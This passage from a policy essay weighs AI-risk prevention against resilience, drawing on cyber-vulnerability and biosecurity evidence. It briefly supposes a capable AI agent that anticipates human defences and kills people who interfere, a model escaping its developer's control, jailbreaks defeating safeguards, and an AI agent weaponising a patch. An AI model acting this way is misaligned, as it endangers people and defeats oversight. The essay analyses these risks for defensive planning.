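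| Irreversible loss, E ($m) | Prevention, full price | Resilience, full price | Prevention, resilience at half price | Resilience at half price | Fall in prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.85 | 4.85 | 3.64 | 8.28 | 25% |
| 20 | 6.70 | 4.10 | 5.79 | 6.68 | 14% |
| 200 | 15.02 | 2.53 | 14.47 | 4.08 | 4% |
| 2,000 | 44.78 | 1.09 | 44.47 | 1.97 | 1% |

When E is $200 million, equal to the absorbable loss, prevention takes 86% of the budget. Halving the price of resilience then raises resilience by 61% but cuts prevention by about 4%, from 15.02 units to 14.47. A minister worried about irreversible harm could therefore fund better defences and still have little reason to loosen restrictions on AI models.

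The planner buys some resilience until E reaches about $39.8 billion, or 199 times the absorbable loss. Beyond that, prevention makes the event so rare that even the first unit of resilience isn't worth its price. The planner then buys no resilience, which economists call a corner solution.

These results assume that resilience does nothing about E. This is true once extinction has happened, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that rebuilding institutions can't reverse it. But resilience might stop a severe catastrophe from becoming irreversible, for instance by keeping enough people alive and enough institutions working to recover. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, similarly argues that a civilisation that handles lesser catastrophes well will be better placed to respond to an extinction-level threat.

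If so, E also falls as y rises, and the return to resilience becomes −p(x)[L′(y) + E′(y)]. Even a small effect could matter. In the last row of the table, the final unit of resilience bought at full price is worth $1 million. If it also removed 1% of E, it would be worth about $1.44 million. The planner would then buy more resilience, and a lower price for resilience would again be a stronger reason to cut prevention.

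A planner therefore needs to know which harms belong in L and which in E. The hardest case is people losing control of an AI system, because researchers disagree about whether society could recover from it.

### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages, each with its own layer of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience, a term the paper uses more narrowly than usual, allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and eventually recover.

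The layers don't correspond exactly to upstream and downstream measures. Response and resilience are mostly downstream, but so is some prevention, such as DNA synthesis screening.

A threat has to get past all three layers to cause extinction, so the probability of extinction is:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then causes extinction.

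Suppose c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, which makes the probability of extinction 0.1%. Halving any one of the three reduces it to 0.05%, so equal proportional cuts are worth the same at every layer. An absolute cut of a given size is worth more at a layer where the probability is lower. Taking four percentage points off c reduces the probability of extinction to 0.06%, whereas taking four points off e reduces it to 0.02%.

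Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to work out which probability their money can halve the most times. A probability close to 100% may be very hard to halve. A large asteroid impact, for instance, would almost certainly have global effects, so they recommend spending on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies rather than on containing the damage.

If every layer has a decent chance of working, they recommend spending on all three because returns diminish as more is spent on any one layer. This advice applies mainly to large budgets. A funder with little money may do best to spend it all on whichever layer is cheapest to improve, and move to another only after using up the best opportunities in the first.

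Their calculation counts only extinction. A planner who also cares about absorbable losses has an extra reason to favour the first layer, because halving c also halves the number of catastrophes that would have stopped short of extinction, while halving e doesn't prevent any of them.

### When one cause defeats several layers

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they don't consider how the layers interact. In their example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment, so a stronger response could weaken resilience. A more serious problem for AI is that a single cause might defeat several layers.

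One of the threats they classify is an AI agent that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. They point out that a deliberate actor, unlike an asteroid, could anticipate people's plans for survival and respond to them. The abilities that let such an agent get past the first layer would probably help it get past the other two.

Suppose nine in ten threats are ordinary, and each layer of defence stops 90% of the ordinary threats that reach it. The other one in ten comes from a capable AI system that anticipates the defences, and each layer stops only 10% of those.

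Each layer would fail 18% of the time if tested separately against this mix of threats. A planner who assumed that the layers fail independently would multiply the three 18% failure rates together and estimate the probability of extinction at 0.6%. The true probability is 7.4%, about 12 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the AI system.

If better prevention stops every ordinary threat, c halves from 18% to 9%, but the probability of extinction barely changes, falling from 7.38% to 7.29%. Only difficult threats still get through, so g rises from 50% to 90% and e from 82% to 90%. The formula p = c × g × e is still correct, but halving c halves p only if g and e stay the same.

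The planner would do much better by acting on the common cause. If upstream measures halved the share of threats that come from the AI system, the probability of extinction would fall to about 3.7%. Building one layer that doesn't share the others' weakness could help even more. If the last layer stopped 90% of the AI threats as well as the ordinary ones, the probability would fall to 0.9%. But it is far from clear that anyone could build such a layer against a very capable AI system.

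The same principle applies to less extreme harms. A hospital might use one AI model to detect intruders, patch its software and restore its records after an attack. A flaw in that model could disable all three defences at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends preparing independent backups, alternative communications and ways of working without AI-dependent systems before a crisis. A planner should value these measures more highly than testing each one separately would suggest, because their main benefit is that they are less likely to fail when the other defences do.

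### When nobody knows the numbers

All these calculations need values for p, L and E, and experts disagree about them by orders of magnitude. Growiec and Prettner list published estimates of p(doom) ranging from below 0.01% to above 95%. The Australian Treasury lecture describes this as Knightian uncertainty, meaning nobody can assign probabilities the way an insurer would. But it warns against abandoning cost–benefit analysis, because the analysis at least makes people consider how much they could lose.

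If a planner handles disagreement by averaging the estimates, the highest one can dominate the result. In the invented budget example, suppose three advisers estimate E at $20 million, $2 billion and $200 billion. The average is about $67 billion, and 99% of it comes from the highest estimate. A planner who used this average would spend $259 million on prevention and nothing on resilience. With the middle estimate, the planner would spend about $45 million on prevention and $1 million on resilience.

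If the planner has good reason to give the three estimates equal weight, averaging is the right way to minimise expected loss. But the result depends mostly on the adviser with the most extreme estimate, who may have no better evidence than the others. It also depends on the 259th unit of prevention working as the equation predicts, and nobody has experience of spending on that scale.

Lashkari suggests considering a planner who dislikes unknown probabilities and picks the action that does best under the most pessimistic plausible assumptions. This rule can lead to spending nothing, even though it sounds cautious. The assumptions in Jones's simulations include an initial risk as high as 2% and spending that can't reduce the risk at all. If the planner can't rule out both being true at once, that combination is the worst case at every level of spending, and any money spent would be wasted.

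A planner could also try to limit regret, which is how much worse a decision turns out than the best decision the planner could have made with full knowledge. The planner works out the regret for each option in every scenario and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose a planner has to divide $20 million between prevention and resilience, each costing $1 million a unit, without knowing which of three scenarios is true. In the first, the event would cause an irreversible loss, with E at $200 million. In the second, all losses are absorbable. In the third, they are too, but prevention doesn't work, perhaps because a developer abroad publishes the dangerous model anyway. The table shows the expected loss in each scenario, in millions of dollars.

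| Prevention / resilience ($m) | Irreversible loss | Absorbable loss | Prevention fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 0 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 200.0 | 190.5 |
| 16 / 4 | 14.1 | 2.4 | 40.0 | 30.5 |
| 10 / 10 | 19.8 | 1.7 | 18.2 | 8.7 |
| 0 / 20 | 209.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 195.6 |

Spending the whole budget on prevention is disastrous if prevention fails, and spending it all on resilience is disastrous if the loss is irreversible. An even split is never disastrous, but it isn't the best choice when an irreversible loss is possible. Moving just $4 million from an all-prevention budget to resilience lowers the loss in all three scenarios, because the first few units of resilience reduce losses the most.

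The even split depends on the scenarios, so it shouldn't be used as a rule of thumb. If E in the first scenario were ten times larger, at $2 billion, the planner would minimise the largest regret by spending about $15 million on prevention and $5 million on resilience. That is still only part of the way towards spending everything on prevention, which was the result of averaging the three advisers' estimates. Someone could also justify almost any split by inventing an extreme scenario, so the planner needs some reason to take each scenario seriously, even without being able to put a probability on it.

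Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, used the same approach for a decision that is entirely upstream. In Gan's setup, a regulator decides how an AI company divides its computing power between making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers, and must fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan considered 13 possibilities and looked for the shares with the smallest maximum regret.

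In the ten cases where safety research didn't also make AI more capable, not knowing how the research worked mattered very little. The fixed shares kept the probability of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve by choosing from the same options. Where safety research did make AI more capable, this gap reached 5.9 points in one of the main cases. These figures depend on assumed risks and a limited set of options, but they suggest that a planner can act without resolving every disagreement, and that research is most valuable on the unknowns that would change the decision.

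A planner dividing money between prevention and resilience does not know whether prevention would still work if a single developer refused to cooperate, or whether defences would still work against the most capable AI systems. A planner who had funded only one of the two would find it harder to act on the answers. A government that has spent nothing on resilience has no trained staff or tested recovery plans to expand if a dangerous model leaks, and one that has spent nothing on prevention may have no authority to restrict the next model.

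## Two tests: cyberattacks and engineered pandemics

Cyberattacks and engineered pandemics are the two AI hazards with the best evidence on both prevention and preparation, though the evidence is uneven. For cyberattacks, there are public counts of how many flaws AI models have found and how many of those flaws people have fixed. For pandemics, there is one large experiment on how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory, but much less evidence that a planner could use to compare defences.

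| Hazard | Upstream measures | Downstream measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Refusing advanced hacking requests; limiting the strongest models to approved defenders | Finding and patching flaws; extra login checks; divided networks; offline backups |
| Engineered pandemics | Refusing dangerous biology requests; filtering answers; checking customers' identities | Screening DNA orders; disease surveillance; protective equipment; vaccines and medicines |

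### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

To fix a software flaw, someone has to find it, confirm it is real and report it to the program's maintainers. The maintainers then write a patch, which every user has to install. An attacker who finds the flaw can exploit it at any point before a victim installs the patch. By convention, finders keep the details private for 90 days or until about 45 days after a patch comes out, whichever ends first.

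In 2026, AI made the first step, finding software flaws, much easier. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the AI company and about 50 partners used its model Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within weeks. Progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, but Anthropic thinks it now depends on how quickly they can verify, report and patch them.

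Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. The table compares the May figures in eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* with those Anthropic (2026) published in November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
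| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers received about 149 reports a week over this period and patched about 23. At that patching rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if no new reports arrived.

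The true backlog is probably smaller, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in Anthropic's public ledger. He counted 217 fixes there, compared with Anthropic's 629. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them. Nineteen of those weren't vulnerabilities, and six were minor ones. False reports make the backlog look larger than it is and take up time that maintainers could spend on real flaws.

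Companies that fix their own code have moved faster than open-source projects. Anthropic's customers used one of its publicly available models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes much of the difference to open source's reliance on volunteers. Microsoft shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in the first 11 months of 2026, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

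The number of software flaws is a poor guide to how much damage they will do. Hackaday also reports that software-security bodies had catalogued roughly 95,000 flaws by November 2026, of which only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. That is about 0.2%, although the list can't include flaws exploited without anyone noticing. Defenders can therefore prevent a good deal of harm without clearing the backlog, as long as they fix the right flaws first. The US standards agency NIST analysed over 42,000 flaws in 2025 but can't keep up with the new volume, so it now gives priority to those that attackers are exploiting or that affect government and critical software, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

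A patch can also help attackers by revealing what was wrong with the old version. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google discovered an operation in which an AI agent turned a newly released patch into a working attack without human help. Users therefore have less time to install patches than they used to. Canonical, which develops the Ubuntu operating system, has responded by letting some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish testing them. That saves time but raises the risk that a patch will cause new problems. For example, a Microsoft security update from April 2026 could send some servers into a restart loop, and Microsoft had to issue another patch to fix it.

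### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it thought no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It gave the model to organisations such as Apple, Cisco and Microsoft so they could fix their software before other developers built similar models.

OpenAI took a similar approach. In June 2026, it offered a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a limited group of trusted defenders. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders and argued that they needed advanced models before attackers could use such models at scale. The stronger level, Daybreak Red, includes a model for finding unknown flaws and testing how attackers could exploit them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more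 powerful cybersecurity model*. OpenAI also slowed development of its next model, Astra, after finding large advances in the model's cyber abilities.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in testing, the restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, while the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to 1.5%. The figures show that a company can offer very different capabilities to different users, but not how well the refusals would withstand a determined attacker. The restrictions also limit defenders, since those with the lower level of approved access, Daybreak Blue, got a response to only 2% of these requests.

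Restricting access to a model gives defenders a head start, which helps only if they can fix flaws in that time. Open models tend to match the cyber skills of closed ones within about four to seven months, and roughly seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, most of the reported open-source flaws still had no known patch. At 23 patches a week, another month of restricted access would allow about 100 more fixes, or about 400 if maintainers worked four times as fast. Faster patching therefore makes a delay more valuable, and the two are complements until maintainers have fixed the most dangerous flaws.

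Finding more flaws would help an open-source project much less if it already has hundreds of unread reports. One response is OpenAI's Patch the Planet scheme, which helps projects fix the flaws that are found. ITPro reports that more than 30 projects have joined, including cURL and Python.

### A model of discovery and repair

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) examines how a defender should divide money between finding flaws before attackers do and recovering quickly after a break-in. In a Stackelberg game such as this one, the defender commits to an investment first, and the attacker sees it before deciding how hard to search for a flaw. The model is about attacks on AI systems, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads, but the same algebra could describe attacks on ordinary software.

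The defender finds and fixes flaws at rate m. An attacker who makes effort a finds them at rate ra, where r is how productive the search is. The attacker gets there first with probability:

p = ra / (ra + m)

After a break-in, the defender takes 1/μ units of time on average to repair the system, so a higher μ means faster repair. The attacker gains v for each unit of time inside the system and pays c_A for each unit of effort. Searching isn't worth the attacker's while if:

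mμ ≥ θ, where θ = vr/c_A

Either kind of defence can help deter an attack. Better discovery makes a break-in less likely, and faster repair leaves the attacker less time to profit from one. If the defences are too weak to deter the attack, the attacker's optimal effort leads to a break-in with probability 1 − √(mμ/θ).

The defender chooses how much to spend on each investment to minimise total spending plus the expected loss from break-ins. If either investment is cheap enough, the defender buys just enough protection to deter the attacker. If both are very expensive, the defender buys neither and relies on existing protection. At costs in between, the defender buys one or both and accepts some break-ins.

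Majumdar and Chavan illustrate this with an example in which the existing discovery and repair rates are both 1, θ is 4, and the defender loses 8 for each unit of time that the attacker is inside. If raising the discovery rate by one costs 1.2 and raising the repair rate by one costs between about 0.6 and 4.7, their equations imply that the defender should fund both and tolerate some attacks. If raising the repair rate costs more than that, the defender should fund only discovery, and if it costs slightly less, only repair.

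Within the range, discovery and repair are substitutes. If the price of repair falls from 2 to 1, the defender raises the repair rate from 1.53 to 2.16 and cuts the discovery rate from 1.82 to 1.29. The chance of a break-in stays at 17%, but the attacker's expected time inside falls by 29%. Counting only successful attacks would therefore miss the benefit of cheaper repairs.

The model doesn't include restrictions on attackers' AI tools, but these would reduce θ by making searching more expensive or less productive. Majumdar and Chavan vary the attacker's search cost while holding the cost of discovery at 0.6 and repair at 1.2. The table uses their equations to show what the defender buys.

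| Attacker's search cost | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Chance of break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 2.30 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 2.82 | 1.97 | 17% |
| 0.6 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 0% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

When searching for flaws costs very little, attackers search so hard that the defender has little chance of finding them first. The defender accepts frequent break-ins and spends on repair to shorten them. As restrictions raise the attacker's costs, the defender has a better chance of finding flaws first and spends more on discovery but less on repair. Restrictions therefore complement discovery and substitute for repair. Once the attacker gives up, further restrictions let the defender spend less on both.

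The numbers are illustrative, so a hospital or ministry can't use them to find its place in the table. The model also assumes that attackers can see the defences and will stop searching when it is no longer profitable. That may be true of some criminal gangs, but a hostile government might keep going for reasons other than profit.

A separate part of the paper is about whether defenders can ever finish. If the number of possible attacks is fixed, every attack remains discoverable, and repairs last, then the defender will eventually stop them all. If new kinds of attack keep appearing, the defender can eventually stop each one, but there may always be others left to stop.

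Repairs that stop a whole family of attacks can save a lot of time. If there were 100 equally likely attacks and the defender sampled one at random each round, fixing them all one at a time would take about 519 rounds on average. If the attacks fell into ten equal families and each repair stopped a whole family, it would take about 29.

### When infrastructure depends on AI

The damage from a cyberattack also depends on what the victim uses AI for. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming essential to US electricity, transport and communications faster than operators can guard against the risks. AI in turn depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. An AI failure could cause a power cut, and a power cut could disable the AI systems that operators use to restore supply.

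Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace some workers, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene or reverse a mistake. In the discovery-and-repair model, this could lower the repair rate and raise the loss from each break-in. A utility that automates its control room could become less resilient even if it spends more on security software.

They compare the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber risks they still struggle with. They want operators to build in protections now, before AI becomes too expensive to remove or redesign. Restricting dangerous AI models would not solve this problem, since an ordinary malfunction in a permitted system could also cut off power or water.

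### How much AI helped novices in a laboratory

The value of restricting an AI model to prevent engineered pandemics depends partly on how much the model would help someone who couldn't otherwise cause one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of help with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, participants attempted five tasks that modelled parts of the work needed to make a virus. The main test was whether they completed the three core tasks.

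Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among AI users, 69% completed one core task, growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. AI users also generally got further through the work. Of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, 21 were reached by a higher proportion of AI users than of the others.

Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (less likely than without AI) to 2.62 times. The models had no safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, so filters can't explain the modest benefit. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

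These estimates give a rough idea of how many of this group's successes a perfect restriction would have prevented. If AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed, taking it away would prevent about 30% of their successes. At 2.62 times, it would prevent about 62%. This assumes that the same number of people would try without AI, although some might never start.

The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

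The trial also can't show what later models would do. Most participants' work predates GPT-5's release in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate or applying them to AI systems with better laboratory tools. The trial tested novices working alone, so it doesn't measure how much AI helps trained scientists. On the other hand, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike a real attacker, didn't have to obtain materials or combine the steps into a complete project.

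### Safeguards and pandemic defences in one calculation

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to compare restrictions on AI models with pandemic defences. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some agreed level. This one includes an "uplift model", which estimates how much more harm people could do with an AI assistant than without it.

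In their model, a is the number of serious attempts each year and D is the average damage from a success. Some people give up sooner than others, so f(t) describes how much time they are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The expected harm each year is:

R = aD ∫ p(t)f(t) dt

An assistant without safeguards raises p(t), because people get further in the same time. The trial by Hong and colleagues offers some evidence of how much. Safeguards then take time to evade. If r is the number of requests a person needs, Q is how many they would make per week without safeguards, and E(r) is the time they lose to evasion, then:

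p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

For example, if someone needs four weeks of help from the assistant and spends another four getting past its safeguards, they reach the same chance of success in eight weeks instead of four. A developer can estimate this delay by paying testers to try to evade the safeguards. The uplift is the difference between R with the protected assistant and R with no assistant.

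Clymer and colleagues point out that societal defences fit into the same formula. Some, such as screening DNA orders, reduce the chance of success, p(t), and others, such as vaccines, reduce the damage, D.

In an invented case, there are ten attempts a year, and each success does $1 billion of damage. Six in ten people will spend four weeks on an attempt, three in ten will spend eight weeks, and one in ten will spend twelve. Without an AI assistant, the three groups' chances of success are 0%, 0.5% and 2%. An assistant without safeguards raises them to 1%, 4% and 10%. Safeguards use up four weeks of everyone's time, which lowers the chances to 0%, 1% and 4%. The table shows the expected harm in millions of dollars a year.

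| | Existing defences | Defences that halve the damage |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 35 | 17.5 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 280 | 140 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 70 | 35 |

With existing defences, the safeguards prevent $210 million of harm a year. If better defences halve the damage, the same safeguards prevent only $105 million. The better defences prevent $140 million a year without the safeguards but only $35 million with them, so the two are substitutes.

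The table also shows that judging defences only by uplift understates their benefit. With safeguards in place, better defences reduce total harm by $35 million but uplift by only $17.5 million. The other half of the benefit comes from reducing harm from attacks that people could have carried out without AI. A planner should count that half, even though a developer that has to keep uplift below a limit would have no reason to.

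Two obstacles can be complements when each one only delays the attacker. Suppose an attacker is willing to spend up to twelve months on an attempt that would take six with an unprotected assistant. Safeguards that add four months wouldn't stop this person, and neither would a screening rule that adds four months. Together they would raise the time needed to fourteen months, and the person would give up. The screening rule is therefore worth more with the safeguards than without them. But either obstacle alone would stop someone willing to spend only eight months, so against that person the screening rule adds nothing once the safeguards are in place. To predict how the two will interact, a planner needs to know how persistent attackers are, and there is very little evidence about that.

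### What pandemic defences can do

Screening DNA orders can prevent an outbreak, while most other pandemic defences limit the damage from one. Bengio and colleagues list early detection networks, contact tracing and quarantine as ways to contain an attack, and stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and medical equipment as ways to recover from one.

Early detection is useful because outbreaks can grow exponentially. If infections double every week and a treatment takes 20 weeks to prepare, starting three weeks earlier means about one-eighth as many people are infected when it is ready. But surveillance does little good if nobody acts on the warning. Protective equipment can slow the spread while a treatment is being prepared, and a stockpile of masks can help against many airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has identified yet. Vaccines can offer more lasting protection, but most work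 against only one disease or a few related ones.

Like most resilience measures, these defences are largely untested against AI-related threats. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers have the advantage over defenders in biology and that AI might increase it. AI could also speed up the development of medicines, so the balance may change.

The Covid-19 pandemic gives a rough idea of how much a planner could afford to spend. As Jones noted, the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP, or about $3,400 per person at current incomes. Halving the losses from a similar pandemic that came once every 50 years would be worth about $34 per American a year, before counting lives saved. That is a maximum price for a programme that works, and it doesn't show that any particular programme would.

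Much of this benefit doesn't depend on AI, because vaccines and protective equipment also help against natural outbreaks. If one in ten such pandemics were AI-assisted attacks, a perfect restriction on AI models would lower the programme's value only from $34 to about $31 a year. Restricting AI is therefore a weak reason to cut spending on general pandemic defences. DNA screening, by contrast, is mainly meant to stop deliberate attacks and dangerous laboratory mistakes, so a restriction that prevented most such attacks would remove a much larger share of its value.

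### How the two hazards differ

Repairing software is usually easier than protecting a population. The more serious vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found took an average of two weeks to patch, and a finished patch costs almost nothing to copy. Some users will still take months to install it, and others have old equipment that can't run it. A vaccine has to be developed and tested, and then health services have to get doses to millions of people.

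However, developers may have more time to correct a failed biology safeguard. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a jailbreak suddenly defeated all of an assistant's safeguards, but the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit because attempts to misuse the assistant took so long. During that time, the developer could strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues warn that this approach works less well when a few requests can quickly cause serious harm, as might happen with a cyberattack.

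Cyberattackers can also learn faster from failure. They can try thousands of targets, study each new patch and change their methods the same day. Since many of them want money, making break-ins shorter and less profitable can persuade some to stop. Someone trying to start a pandemic would probably get far fewer attempts and much less feedback, but a single success could keep spreading without further effort. Faster repair may also be less of a deterrent to an attacker whose aim is to cause harm.

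Cyberattacks and engineered pandemics differ most in their worst outcomes. Society can absorb or repair the losses from most cyberattacks, although the worst could become more severe as power and water systems come to depend on AI. An engineered pandemic could kill far more people than any previous cyberattack, and some researchers worry that one could permanently damage civilisation. As the earlier budget example showed, cheaper resilience is a much weaker reason to cut prevention when a large irreversible loss is possible. Better patching could therefore justify loosening restrictions on cyber capabilities well before better vaccines justified loosening those on biology.

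That conclusion applies only if the biology restrictions would prevent attacks. For novices using mid-2025 models, the evidence suggests the restrictions might have prevented fewer than a third of successes, with a wide margin of error. The case for strict controls on biology therefore depends mainly on what newer models can do and how much they help people who already have laboratory skills.

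## Who pays, and whether resilience weakens the pressure for safety

So far, we have assumed that a single planner pays for both investments and counts every loss. In practice, AI developers choose most upstream measures, while governments, companies and households pay for most resilience. Each looks mainly at its own costs and benefits, so both investments can be too small. Resilience might also make developers less careful if they expect society to cope with their failures.

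### Why both sides spend too little

A developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests pays for the training and may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Most of the people it protects pay it nothing. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of harm, but only $5 million of that harm would have fallen on the developer through lawsuits and lost sales. Society would gain a net $40 million, but the developer would lose $5 million, so it doesn't buy the safeguard.

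Developers can underinvest in safety even when their customers want safer models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider can make the model safer for every agency, and each agency can train its own version further. Both kinds of training are upstream because they change the AI system.

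In the main version of the model, accidents cost the provider nothing directly. It gains from safety only through the fees it negotiates, so it receives just part of the benefit. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, charges a subscription, and must do four times as much training to double the benefit to the agencies. If the agencies also do some training themselves, Tsoy's equations imply that the provider does about a quarter as much training as would maximise the industry's combined profit. The agencies make up the difference, so the chatbots are just as safe, but the industry pays more for that safety than necessary. These results are for everyday errors, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks.

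People who pay for resilience have a similar problem. A hospital that divides its network into compartments also protects the suppliers and other hospitals connected to it, but they don't help pay for the work. A minister who builds a stockpile has to fund it now, but the benefit may come years after the next election, and voters may never notice the disaster the stockpile prevented.

### Safeguards, patches, vaccines and backups

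Economists call something a public good if people can benefit without paying and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. Hirshleifer (1983) showed in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that the amount people provide voluntarily depends on how their contributions combine. The benefit may depend on the total of all contributions, the weakest one or the best one.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies this to computer security and illustrates it with a city's defences. The city's safety might depend on the total work builders put into a wall, on the wall's lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the highest one.

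Suppose four organisations each face a loss of $100 million/(1 + protection), and each unit of effort costs $1 million. The table compares what they do separately with what would be best for all four.

| What protection depends on | Effort when each acts alone | Best effort for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 9 units in total | 19 units in total |
| Weakest contribution | Up to 9 units each | 9 units each |
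| Best contribution | 9 units from one organisation | 19 units from one organisation |

When the outcome depends on total effort, nobody wants to add more once the group has 9 units, because the other three would get most of the benefit. When it depends on the weakest contribution, nobody can rely on someone else's effort, so all four may choose the best level. They could also get stuck at a lower level, since nobody gains by doing more than the others.

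Hirshleifer found that underprovision of a public good is much less severe when the smallest contribution determines how much is provided, and worse when the largest one does. Laboratory experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly supported this pattern.

When several AI models can do the same harm, an attacker can choose the least protected one, so safety depends on the weakest contributor. Hirshleifer's encouraging result for such cases may not apply to AI developers. In Varian's model, reliability depends on the contributor with the least to gain relative to its cost, and it falls as more contributors with different costs join. If effort cost one of the four organisations $4 million a unit, it would stop at 4 units, and the others would have no reason to do more. The group would do best at about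 6.6 units each, so the other three would gain by helping to pay for the fourth organisation's effort. Large AI developers might similarly gain by giving smaller ones free safety tools, but a developer that attracts customers by having no safeguards might refuse them.

Software patches involve all three types. Finding flaws depends largely on total effort, since each search may turn up something new. Writing a patch depends on the best effort, because everyone can use the same good patch. Installing it often depends on the weakest effort, since a single unpatched computer can let an attacker into a whole network. A government might therefore fund a few excellent teams to write patches, but spend its installation budget on the organisations that are furthest behind.

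**Vaccines** also change type. Developing one depends on the best effort, while slowing an outbreak depends more on how many people get vaccinated.

Local backups don't fit any of the three types well, because the organisation that keeps them gets most of the benefit. A hospital may still underinvest in backups if its patients would bear much of the harm or if neighbouring hospitals would have to take ambulances diverted from it.

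### Planning a response together

After a serious AI failure, developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would all have to act, and none of them controls all the others. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on prevention and neglect coordination among these groups.

The capability thresholds in these policies mostly trigger action within one company and treat each hazard separately. Mengesha thinks current policies lack clear plans for events such as a cyberattack that disrupts safety procedures in a biology laboratory, or a model that escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself.

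Coordinated response is undersupplied because its benefits are spread widely, while its costs fall on the companies that have to slow development, limit deployment or keep staff on standby. Companies also prefer to stay flexible, because a precise public commitment would weaken their position in negotiations with regulators and competitors, and a badly chosen threshold could cause false alarms or miss real harm.

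Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg in which people could contribute money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

Other fields have found ways to coordinate in advance. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health threats within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents. Mengesha proposes a "scenario response registry" for AI, which would work as follows:

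1. An independent panel would write a set of possible emergencies.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit.
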